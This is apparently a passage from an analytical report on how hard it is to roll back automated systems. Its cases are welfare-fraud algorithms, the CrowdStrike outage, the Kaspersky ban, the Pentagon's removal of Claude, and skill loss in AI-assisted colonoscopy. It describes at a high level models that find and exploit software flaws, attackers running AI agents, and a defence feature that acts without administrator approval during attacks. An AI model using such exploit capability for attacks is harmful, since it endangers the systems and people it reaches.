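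Dedyaev uses "institutional ratchet" to mean that ordinary politics moves such systems towards control, while moving them back takes a court, a legislative ban or a scandal. This differs from the pattern Higgs described because it concerns a system's purpose, not its size. The proposed cause is that agencies can count money saved and offenders caught more easily than crises that never happened. New York's labour department claimed to have prevented more than $36 billion of fraud, but could not document the figure when state auditors asked for evidence.

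Michigan is the strongest example. Its fraud-detection system, launched in 2013, could declare someone a fraudster without human involvement and demand repayment with a heavy penalty. It falsely accused roughly 40,000 people. According to Dedyaev, switching the system on took one administrative decision, while undoing it took nine years of lawsuits and legislation and a $20 million settlement. Even then, the system did not return to its original purpose. New legislation restricted the search for fraud, which also gave that search a firmer legal footing.

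The claim that systems removed under compulsion come back rests on this one case, and the claim is weaker than it sounds. An agency that pays unemployment benefit needs some way to find fraud, and the victims mainly wanted the agency to stop accusing innocent people. The nine years are also how long they waited for redress. According to the study's timeline, the automated accusations were made between 2013 and 2015, so the worst part of the system ran for about two years.

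Dedyaev chose the six cases to show different parts of the mechanism, so the three that moved towards control don't show how common such moves are. He graded everything alone, and quiet changes leave fewer documents than scandals do. The Los Angeles result is provisional because researchers have not yet published the main experiment. He also treats the Michigan system as a product of the pandemic when he rejects the explanation that crises cause the drift, but the system began seven years earlier. This weakens one of his comparisons, though not the account of Michigan itself.

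Designers may learn more from the features that seem to have prevented drift than from the ratchet. In Los Angeles County, a mistaken prediction gives somebody help they didn't need, so the government pays for the error. Staff use the prediction as one input to their own decision, no law ties a person's rights to it, and outside researchers keep testing the programme. Washington adds a fifth feature, a goal of support written into statute, which the legislature has revisited twice. However, stability is not always good. Allegheny County's system also kept its human judgement at the start of the process and did not drift, but families had no way to appeal.

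France's camera trial has some of the same protections. A person decides whether to act on each alert, and no one loses a right because the software flags a bag. These protections may help explain why the list of eight situations has not grown since 2023. They did not stop the software from spreading to more places for longer periods, because an operator who can ignore an alert still has no say over where the cameras run.

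## Cyber defence: removing protection while attackers keep their tools

A company that drops its security software may face different attacks from those it faced before, because attackers keep improving their tools in the meantime, whereas a city that drops a police algorithm goes back to roughly the kind of crime it had before. This makes cyber defences harder to roll back than systems for street cameras or airport queues. The best-documented failure in the field, at the American security company CrowdStrike, also showed how long it can take to undo one small change to a defensive system.

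### One faulty file and 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, monitors customers' computers for intrusions and blocks those it detects. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out a small update to the Windows version that crashed machines that received it. Microsoft, in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines still had to cancel flights and hospitals had to postpone appointments, because CrowdStrike sells mainly to large organisations, many of which run critical services.

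Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. When an ordinary program fails, Windows closes it and keeps running, but a failure in kernel code stops the whole machine. Security companies accept this risk for reasons set out in Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024). From the kernel, a monitor can see and block every program that starts and every file that changes. It can load early enough to catch malicious software that starts before ordinary programs do, and it can process heavy network traffic faster. It is also difficult for intruders to switch off, even with an administrator's privileges. However, software built to resist removal by an intruder is also harder for its owner to get around when it goes wrong.

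CrowdStrike updates Falcon in two ways. New versions of the program go through long testing, including Microsoft's certification. Between versions, the company sends out small files of behaviour patterns for the installed program to look for. These files contain data and no code, so they don't need a new certification and the company can respond quickly to new kinds of attack.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a version of the program released in February 2024, five months before the crash. That version could detect attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other. The definition for this detection listed 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20. This did no harm at first, because every pattern accepted any value for the 21st input and the program never read it. One of the patterns sent on 19 July required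 a specific value there. The program tried to read the missing input, accessed invalid memory and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's checking tool had passed the file because it was also built to expect 21 inputs.

The damage came from Falcon's privileged position and from the decision to send the pattern file to customers without releasing it in stages. Falcon's AI models, which CrowdStrike treats as separate from the pattern files, played no part in the crash. But either of the two causes could do similar damage to a defence that relied entirely on AI.

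CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but most machines that had already crashed did so again at each restart, before they could fetch the correction. Someone had to start each machine in safe mode, a stripped-down version of Windows, and delete the file, as GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* explained. Staff had to do this by hand unless they could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. Machines with encrypted disks often needed a recovery key as well. Microsoft (2024) had more than 5,000 support engineers working on the problem around the clock. If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million repairs would have taken about 2.1 million hours.

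In its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of its Windows sensors, the copies of Falcon on customers' machines, were online again by 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so by 29 July it was roughly back to normal. The 97% overstates the recovery among crashed machines because it includes machines that never crashed. If a quarter of the sensors had gone down, for example, 3% still missing would mean that 12% of the crashed machines were offline. A customer who had removed Falcon would also have counted as missing, so the 99% shows that nearly everyone was running it again within ten days.

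### Few customers left

Software companies measure customer losses by gross retention, the share of recurring revenue they keep from existing customers, excluding any extra purchases. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CrowdStrike's gross retention was over 97% in the quarter to 31 October 2024, the first full quarter after the failure, down less than half a percentage point. These are the company's own figures, and they measure revenue, so a hundred small customers could leave without changing them much.

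One quarter is too short to settle the matter, because many customers had contracts lasting a year or more. But SaaStr's *CrowdStrike Just Had Its Best Quarter Ever* says gross retention stayed at 97% in every quarter of the following financial year, by which time many of those contracts had come up for renewal. CrowdStrike reported a further rise in retention in August 2026. The failure seems to have affected new business more. Recurring revenue was growing by 27% a year in late 2024, down from 35% a year earlier, although growth often slows at large companies anyway. But by November 2026 CrowdStrike was adding recurring revenue 58% faster than a year before and had agreed to buy another security company, Zscaler, for about $43.9 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026).

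Customers had decent reasons to stay, so calling this lock-in would be too simple. Falcon was good at stopping intrusions, and rival products also ran in the kernel, so leaving meant paying to install another product that could fail in the same way. CrowdStrike also had a very strong incentive not to repeat the mistake. It began releasing pattern files in stages, starting with a small group of machines, and let customers choose when to receive them. However, a customer who waits a day for an update goes without the new protection for that day.

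The compensation is more troubling. CrowdStrike offered some customers discount packages, which it said were leading to longer contracts and wider use of its products. A hospital group that accepted discounted extra services might have ended 2024 more dependent on Falcon than it was before Falcon crashed its computers. The group may have got a good deal, but switching would have become harder soon after the crash gave it the best reason to consider leaving.

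### Moving security software out of the kernel

Microsoft met the main security companies in September 2024 to discuss a safer design. In Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024), the Slovak company ESET supported changes that made Windows more stable but insisted that kernel access remain an option. CrowdStrike wrote that Windows still needed significant work before a strong security product could do without a kernel driver.

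The redesign was slow. In *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), Microsoft announced a private trial for selected vendors, starting in July 2025. In March 2026 Geller, a reporter for Cybersecurity Dive, wrote that customers might wait years for results. According to Microsoft's *What's next*, the new platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026, 28 months after the failure.

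Under the new design, the security product runs as an ordinary program, while Windows sends it events and carries out its blocking requests. According to ilSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11*, the first version covers files, running programs, the registry (where Windows keeps its settings) and the objects through which programs share resources. Network traffic, which many vendors collect with kernel drivers, is not on that list. Eight suppliers plan to adopt the design, but they won't all drop their old drivers immediately. A faulty product could still freeze, slow the machine down or block the wrong thing, but it should be much less likely to stop Windows from starting.

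Microsoft has also added Quick Machine Recovery, a feature that detects widespread startup failures, then downloads and applies a repair without a technician at each desk. It is off by default on the professional and enterprise editions. This keeps customers in control, but their administrators must enable it before the next failure to benefit from it. Microsoft requires security vendors in its partner programme to test their updates rigorously and release them gradually.

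These changes make a bad update easier to reverse. They do less for a customer who wants to change supplier, because replacement and retraining cost as much as before. They also increase everyone's reliance on Microsoft, which sells a competing security product, Defender, and now controls the interface that its competitors use. The trade is probably worthwhile for most customers, since they already depended on Microsoft for Windows.

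### Kaspersky and the hundred-day removal

Unlike CrowdStrike's customers, American users of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, could not choose whether to stay. American officials feared that the Russian government could compel the company to spy on its users, tamper with updates or withhold them. Kaspersky denied that it would help any government to spy. The case against it relied mainly on what Russia could make it do with its software, which has privileged access to almost everything on a machine.

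The first ban applied only to government computers. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security gave civilian federal agencies 30 days to find Kaspersky products, 60 days to plan their removal and 90 days to start removing them. Congress then wrote a ban into law, effective from October 2018. Only about 15% of agencies had found any of the software, so removing it was a fairly small job. Finding it took some work, though, because Kaspersky also licensed its technology to companies that built it into their products.

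The second ban covered the whole country. On 20 June 2024 the Commerce Department announced that Kaspersky could not sell new products to Americans after 20 July or send them updates after 29 September, which gave customers about 100 days to find a replacement. People could legally keep using the software, but antivirus software without updates becomes less useful as new malware appears, so the government could phase out the product without inspecting anyone's computer.

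Kaspersky closed its American business and arranged to move its roughly one million American customers to UltraAV, a little-known product from the American company Pango. In September, Kaspersky's software replaced itself with UltraAV on many Windows machines. Kaspersky had emailed customers about the change, but some missed the emails or did not understand that the switch would be automatic. Several thought they had caught a virus, and others reported that UltraAV came back after they uninstalled it. Mac and phone users had to install the replacement themselves.

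The handover relied on the power that had worried the government, a supplier's ability to change the software on a million private computers overnight. It still removed the supplier and kept the function, in the terms used earlier for police cameras. Rival products could easily take over because the antivirus market is mature and Windows includes a free product. Users complained mostly about consent. Businesses had a harder time because they had to choose, test and install a replacement on all their machines, but the ban gave them a deadline and a reason to switch that a security manager could not easily have created alone.

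### AI defenders, and what happens when they disappear

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave access to a group of companies and software maintainers, including Microsoft, Apple, Google, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It also gave access to about 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, similarly gives defenders access to its strongest models.

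The members of Glasswing use the model mostly to search their own code. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single release of its Firefox browser after a search with the model, but nobody knows how many of them an attacker would have found and used. Repair was also much slower than discovery at first. When Anthropic announced the programme, maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found.

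If Mozilla lost access to the model, it would keep the fixes it had already made, but programmers change Firefox every day, and their new code contains new flaws. Attackers with a comparable model could search that code as soon as it came out, while Mozilla would have to search it with weaker tools.

Other uses of AI need the system to keep running. Clubic's *Microsoft Defender va pouvoir protéger les systèmes vulnérables* (2026) describes a Defender feature that Microsoft introduced in November 2026 for the days between a patch's release and its installation, which attackers often exploit. The feature uses AI to identify exposed machines and plan temporary restrictions, such as blocking a network connection. It simulates their effects on 90 days of the organisation's real activity. An administrator must approve the restrictions, except during an attack, when the feature can act without approval.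 They are lifted automatically once the patch is installed, and administrators can reverse them earlier.

This is a better ending than most of the measures in this history have had, because each restriction ends when the danger is removed, without a vote or meeting. But this applies only to individual restrictions, not to the feature as a whole. An organisation that gets used to the protection may take longer to make repairs, and would then be in more danger if it gave the feature up. The feature is still in preview, so there is no evidence yet on whether this happens.

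A supplier can also withdraw a model or lose the ability to offer it. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 after its launch in 2026 and OpenAI's pause that September showed that even the leading companies cannot promise uninterrupted service. OpenAI's pause fell mainly on its own work with its most capable models, so it is weaker evidence of the risk to customers. How much a customer loses depends on the work. A software company can postpone a search of its code by two weeks with little harm, but a company that relies on a model to respond to intrusions at night needs a substitute that evening, and its staff may be out of practice. Members of a restricted programme may have few alternatives, because any equally strong model is likely to be restricted as well.

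Attackers do not face the same risk. In November 2026 CrowdStrike accused a group linked to China of using AI agents built on DeepSeek, a Chinese family of models, against government ministries. A headline in OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* (2026) puts the total at more than 200 organisations in 11 days. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in reporting them. But whether or not its accusation is right, anyone can download DeepSeek's open models and run them privately, and no company can switch those copies off. When an American laboratory suspends a model for safety reasons, defenders using it lose it at once, while attackers with downloaded models carry on.

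### Why the old defence may not bring back the old safety

The table illustrates the mechanism with invented figures for an organisation's yearly chance of a serious intrusion under three defences.

| Defence | Against the attackers of 2024 | Against the attackers of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff with conventional software | 10% | 24% |
| AI monitor the organisation uses | 6% | 12% |
| Rival AI monitor | 7% | 13% |

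An organisation that installs the AI monitor in 2024 cuts its risk from 10% to 6%. If it removes the monitor two years later, its risk rises to 24%, rather than returning to the 10% its managers might reasonably have expected. Removal now adds 12 percentage points of risk, up from 4 in 2024, though the organisation has done nothing except keep the product. This happens even without lost skills or a long contract, which would make going back harder still.

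Better attackers do not always make going back more harmful. The protection lost is the gap between the old defence and the new one, so it grows only if the old defence deteriorates more than the new one. If attackers also learned to fool the AI monitor, and its figure for 2026 were 22%, the gap would be only 2 points, smaller than in 2024. This could plausibly happen to an intrusion monitor that attackers have had two years to study.

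Some older defences also remain effective against attackers with better AI models. An organisation can set Windows to run only software from an approved list, which Microsoft says can durably block nearly all malware. A better model can help an attacker write new malicious programs faster, but none of them will be on the list. The policy is inconvenient and does not stop an intruder who steals a password and uses approved programs. Still, if people removed an AI monitor in 2026, they could replace it with the best defence they can build without it, which may be much better than what they had in 2024.

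The table also shows that replacing the organisation's monitor with the rival leaves it 1 point worse off in both 2024 and 2026. Attackers became much more dangerous over that period, which greatly strengthened the case for having some AI monitor but didn't change the case for this one. Suppliers have an incentive to blur this distinction when contracts come up for renewal. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, credited the "Mythos moment", the alarm that followed Anthropic's model, for part of the demand his company saw in 2026. That alarm may well have been a good reason to buy protection, but not much of a reason to buy it from CrowdStrike.

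Changing products can still be risky if it leaves a gap in protection. Suppose the organisation in the table relies on its staff and conventional software for two months while it installs the rival product. That would add about 0.7 points to its risk in 2024 (4 points for a sixth of a year) and 2 points in 2026. Stronger attackers therefore make a slow switch riskier, even between two equally good products. An organisation can avoid most of this added risk by preparing the replacement first and moving its machines over in batches. Kaspersky handled consent badly when it transferred users to UltraAV, but many Windows users had hardly any gap.

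The distinction between product and function matters less when few suppliers can perform the function. Dozens of companies make antivirus software, so the government could ban one with little effect on the market. Very few make models as strong as Mythos. If only two did, and defenders needed one of them, banning one would leave the government with a single alternative, which might not yet have clearance, enough computing capacity or staff who knew the work. This problem was relevant to the US military in 2026, when it set out to remove Claude.

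## Taking Claude out of the US military

At the start of 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models) on the American military's classified networks. On 27 February President Trump ordered the government to stop using it. The Pentagon said it had done so on 5 October, 220 days later and during a war. Few governments have tried to remove an AI system their staff relied on so heavily.

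### How the military came to rely on one model

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes. A Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then gave it a Top Secret clearance. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and in July it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A rival that applied later would have faced similar vetting, which probably helps explain why Claude had no rivals on the classified networks.

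The terms for military use allowed far more than the commercial ones, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They ruled out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a copy already running on military systems.

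### The dispute over "all lawful purposes"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new platform for the department's unclassified work. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing any lawful use. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon answered that the law already prohibited the uses that worried Anthropic, and that commanders, not a supplier, should decide how to fight within the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had wanted officials to call it in real time whenever they needed an exception. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that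 the company had never objected to a particular military operation. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave him three days to accept the clause. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either ban Claude by declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label usually given to firms with ties to hostile governments, or use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February.

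### The order and the memo

The next afternoon, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that used its products six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said Anthropic would keep providing its services for no more than six months. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the following day.

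CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* describes the detailed instructions that Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, issued in early March. Commanders had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, including from systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, and contractors had the same time to stop using them on defence work. Only Davies could grant an exemption, and she would consider one only for mission-critical work that directly supported national security operations and had no viable alternative. The unit also had to submit a plan for limiting the risk.

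This rule put the burden on whoever wanted to keep the product, much as a sunset clause does with legislators who want a renewal. It also gave units a reason to report where they could not do without Claude. The number of requests would be a good measure of dependence if the department published it.

Some civilian agencies moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce, blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it within a week. These agencies seem mostly to have switched off a general assistant that staff used through a website, while the Pentagon took seven months to carry out the same order because it had to rebuild working systems.

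### What depended on Claude

The most important system was Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, run by the American company Palantir. Analysts use it to search satellite images, drone footage and other data. According to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, the data then went to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets, and officials often used the technology to prepare one-page briefs for their superiors. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS in March that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day. He said a person still took part in the decisions, but AI was doing work that used to take days.

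According to a March Reuters report carried by Military Times, Palantir couldn't just swap in another model because Maven used prompts and workflows (chains of automated tasks) that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software, since prompts tuned on one model can work badly on another. Elsewhere in the department, programmers stood to lose Claude Code and the AI agents they had made to search large amounts of data.

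The Pentagon also had to certify any replacement for Claude before using it on its networks. Joe Saunders, the head of the contractor RunSafe Security, said this could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor said only that it could take months. In the meantime, some staff went back to querying large datasets by hand in programs such as Microsoft Excel.

Habits also made Claude harder to remove. One contractor said that career IT staff hated the order because they had finally made operators comfortable with AI. Some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle.

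These complaints came mostly from anonymous people who liked the product, in the first weeks, when the disruption probably looked worst. But they point to a problem with any contested rollback. People who expect a reversal have little reason to rebuild their work around the replacement. Contractors wondered whether to remove Anthropic's products in a way that would let them switch back quickly, which would have meant keeping the old arrangements in reserve.

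The removal took a little over seven months, well under Saunders's estimate. The Pentagon had a head start on finding a replacement because OpenAI announced a deal with it as the talks with Anthropic collapsed. The department could also test new models while Claude was still running. It helped that Anthropic could not switch Claude off, so the department did not depend on the company's goodwill from day to day.

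### Conflicting accounts of the last months

The Pentagon missed Hegseth's six-month deadline of 27 August and the 180-day deadline in Davies's memo, which fell at the start of September. It did not explain why. Accounts of what happened next differ between Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, the BBC, and Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*.

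| Who | When | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Emil Michael, the under secretary | 10 September | About 90% of the work had moved, and all of Maven had moved "months ago" |
| Several people familiar with the department's AI, speaking to the BBC | Published 5 October | The department was still using Claude the week before, for intelligence work and operations against Iran, and Claude was embedded in Maven |
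| A department official | 5 October | The Pentagon "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" |
| Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief | Reported 14 October | The Pentagon no longer used Claude, and the change had not hampered operations |

Michael and the BBC's sources disagree about Maven. Michael spoke on the record and was in a position to know, but he had led the failed talks and had an interest in showing that the move was going well. The BBC spoke to several people, including former officials and contractors, whose information may have been out of date. Palantir could have moved Maven's standard tools early while some users kept older workflows, but Michael said all of Maven had moved. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official at Georgetown University, took the delay as a sign that such tools are "not just plug and play". Even by Michael's account, about a tenth of the work still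 ran on Claude two weeks after Hegseth's deadline.

Sankar's claim is plausible, although Palantir has an interest in showing that Maven works with any model. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster. In March a contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question, but the models had six months to improve after that.

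Another official told Vincent that they could get as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which did not let staff build agents or use it in their email, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of changing suppliers.

The accounts can't show how much the military depended on AI, because the military kept using Claude until other models were ready. Except for the tasks that went back to Excel, it hardly had to work without an AI model. The agencies that collect messages under Section 702 were in a similar position after their legal authority lapsed.

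### Two court rulings and a pending petition

The Pentagon had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation under one of the laws. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other. The court was unwilling to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

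Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August, the day the six months ended. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that the company did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. By then the Pentagon had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and was relying on its distrust of the company.

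On 25 September the Washington court ruled for the Pentagon, two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the second law covers interference by "any person", hostile or not. The majority thought that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company could not change the model afterwards. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI safety. The outcome was mixed, according to the MeriTalk summary, because the California ruling against the broader restrictions still stands.

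The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC* argues, on the government's side, that a vendor able to withhold or put conditions on critical technology is an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

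Even a complete victory in court for Anthropic would not put Claude back on the military's networks. Lin's injunction expressly left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers. The courts can remove the label and its penalties, but the department would still have to choose Claude again, and might have to test and certify it again and rebuild workflows around it.

### Replacing a supplier and ending a function

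This rollback changed only the supplier, one of the four layers that a rollback can reach. The military kept its authority to analyse intelligence with AI, the same units kept doing so, and Maven continued with models from other companies. By October the Pentagon had contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Nobody in the dispute had wanted the function to end. Hegseth wanted more of it with fewer conditions, and Anthropic wanted to keep supplying it with two exceptions.

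Giving up AI analysis would have been much harder than changing its supplier. Suppose that checking a possible target takes an analyst two hours by hand and 15 minutes with AI. To check a thousand targets a day, the military would need 250 analysts working eight-hour days without AI, and about 31 with it. Without AI, those 31 could check only about 125 targets a day. These times are invented, but they show why a smooth change of supplier is little evidence of whether the military could or would give up AI analysis.

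The military's use of AI seems to have grown while it was removing Claude. The BBC's sources said some military departments had adopted OpenAI's tools more widely in recent months. One official told Vincent that staff could not bring work to a meeting unless they had run it through AI at least once.

Whether the rollback corrected anything depends on what one thinks the mistake was. If the mistake was letting a company limit lawful military operations, the Pentagon removed that company but may not have removed the limits. OpenAI says its defence contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Pentagon may see no conflict, since it holds that the law already forbids the uses Anthropic objected to.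 If the mistake was using AI to help choose targets at this speed, changing the supplier did not correct it.

Anthropic's departure was also only partial. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", for its supply chain or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. That is a narrower claim than the October statement that the Pentagon had stopped all use. He had earlier called Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws, a separate national security matter. The rest of the government never fully broke with the company, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos in April.

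At the start of December, Anthropic opened a newer version to vetted public-sector security teams through a government cloud service. Unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that participants in an earlier pilot had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws in four months, though Anthropic did not say how many were serious or had been repaired. The government found it harder to refuse a product that few others could match, despite its dispute with the company.

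The case is still good evidence that a government can remove a deeply embedded supplier, even in wartime and when the removal is more complicated than other forced removals of software had been. But the order came publicly from the president, who threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition. An official who only suspected that a system was doing harm would have much less power to override reluctant users.

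### Was relying on one model a mistake?

Michael told reporters in September that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic. He said the leading model changes so often that any one supplier might fall behind and leave the military with inferior tools. He wants the Pentagon to have several models available at once.

Running several certified models should make it much easier to drop a supplier. If Maven already runs three, the Pentagon can move work from one to another without a year of certification, and no company can use the difficulty of replacing it as a bargaining chip. The Pentagon must test each new version of every model and keep workflows working on all of them, but it learned in 2026 how hard it is to replace a model without a certified alternative in place.

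Using several models does less to reduce dependence on Palantir. Palantir's Maven connects users to the models and contains the workflows and data connections. Some American allies also use it to share intelligence with Washington. As models become easier to swap, users have less reason to leave Maven, and replacing it would be a far bigger job than replacing Claude was.

Having several suppliers also makes it less likely that the military will ever have to work without AI. If one company withdraws its model or loses its clearance, the work moves to another, which is what a commander would want in a war. However, the Pentagon would have fewer chances to learn which tasks its staff could still do by hand. The models may also share weaknesses. If they all misread the same kind of satellite image, for instance, switching between them would not correct the error.

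## What happens to human skill when the AI is switched off

The Pentagon replaced one AI model with others, and apart from some data work in Excel, its staff never had to show how well they could still work without AI. Some hospitals have come closer to testing this. Clinics that adopted AI for colonoscopy, the examination of the large bowel with a camera, still did some examinations without it, so researchers could compare doctors' unaided work before and after they got used to the tool.

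### The Polish colonoscopy study

Doctors use colonoscopy to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of their work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI tools analyze the camera's video and mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the system switched itself on or off depending on the date of the examination. The researchers looked back at examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the introduction. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the tool. All 19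 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

Before they began using the AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. They found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before, at roughly six per 100 examinations, though the numbers were too small to rule out a change.

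On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%. That was 2.9 points higher than on days without it, but 3.1 points lower than before the centres had any AI, although the 3.1-point drop could be due to chance. If using the AI weakened the doctors' unaided work, comparing days with and without it overstates the tool's benefit. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the benefit found in randomised trials. An organisation that turned off its intrusion monitor for a week to measure its value would have the same problem. Its staff might do worse than they did before they had the monitor, and the organisation would count their lost skill as a benefit of the product.

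### Why the cause is uncertain

The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, pointed out that busier or more tired doctors might find less. The researchers could not check this because they had no record of how long the doctors spent searching.

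The patients changed too. They were slightly younger, which should lower the rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex left a fall of about the same size, but the study could not adjust for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 40% of the later patients. Chance may also explain some of the fall, because the centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, also had the largest fall, and unusually high figures tend to drop back anyway. The study did not include similar clinics that had no AI during the same months, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

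Even if the AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that people with so much experience could lose it in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. The distinction matters for a rollback, since people can probably drop a bad habit faster than they can relearn a skill. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the same journal, argue that doctors with a reliable tool practise searching less and give more attention to other parts of the job. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. In their reply, the Polish researchers said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

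### Later trials found no lasting loss

The best later evidence comes from Norway. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori worked on both this study and the Polish one. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

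| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, and suggest that any harm may fade once the tool is removed.

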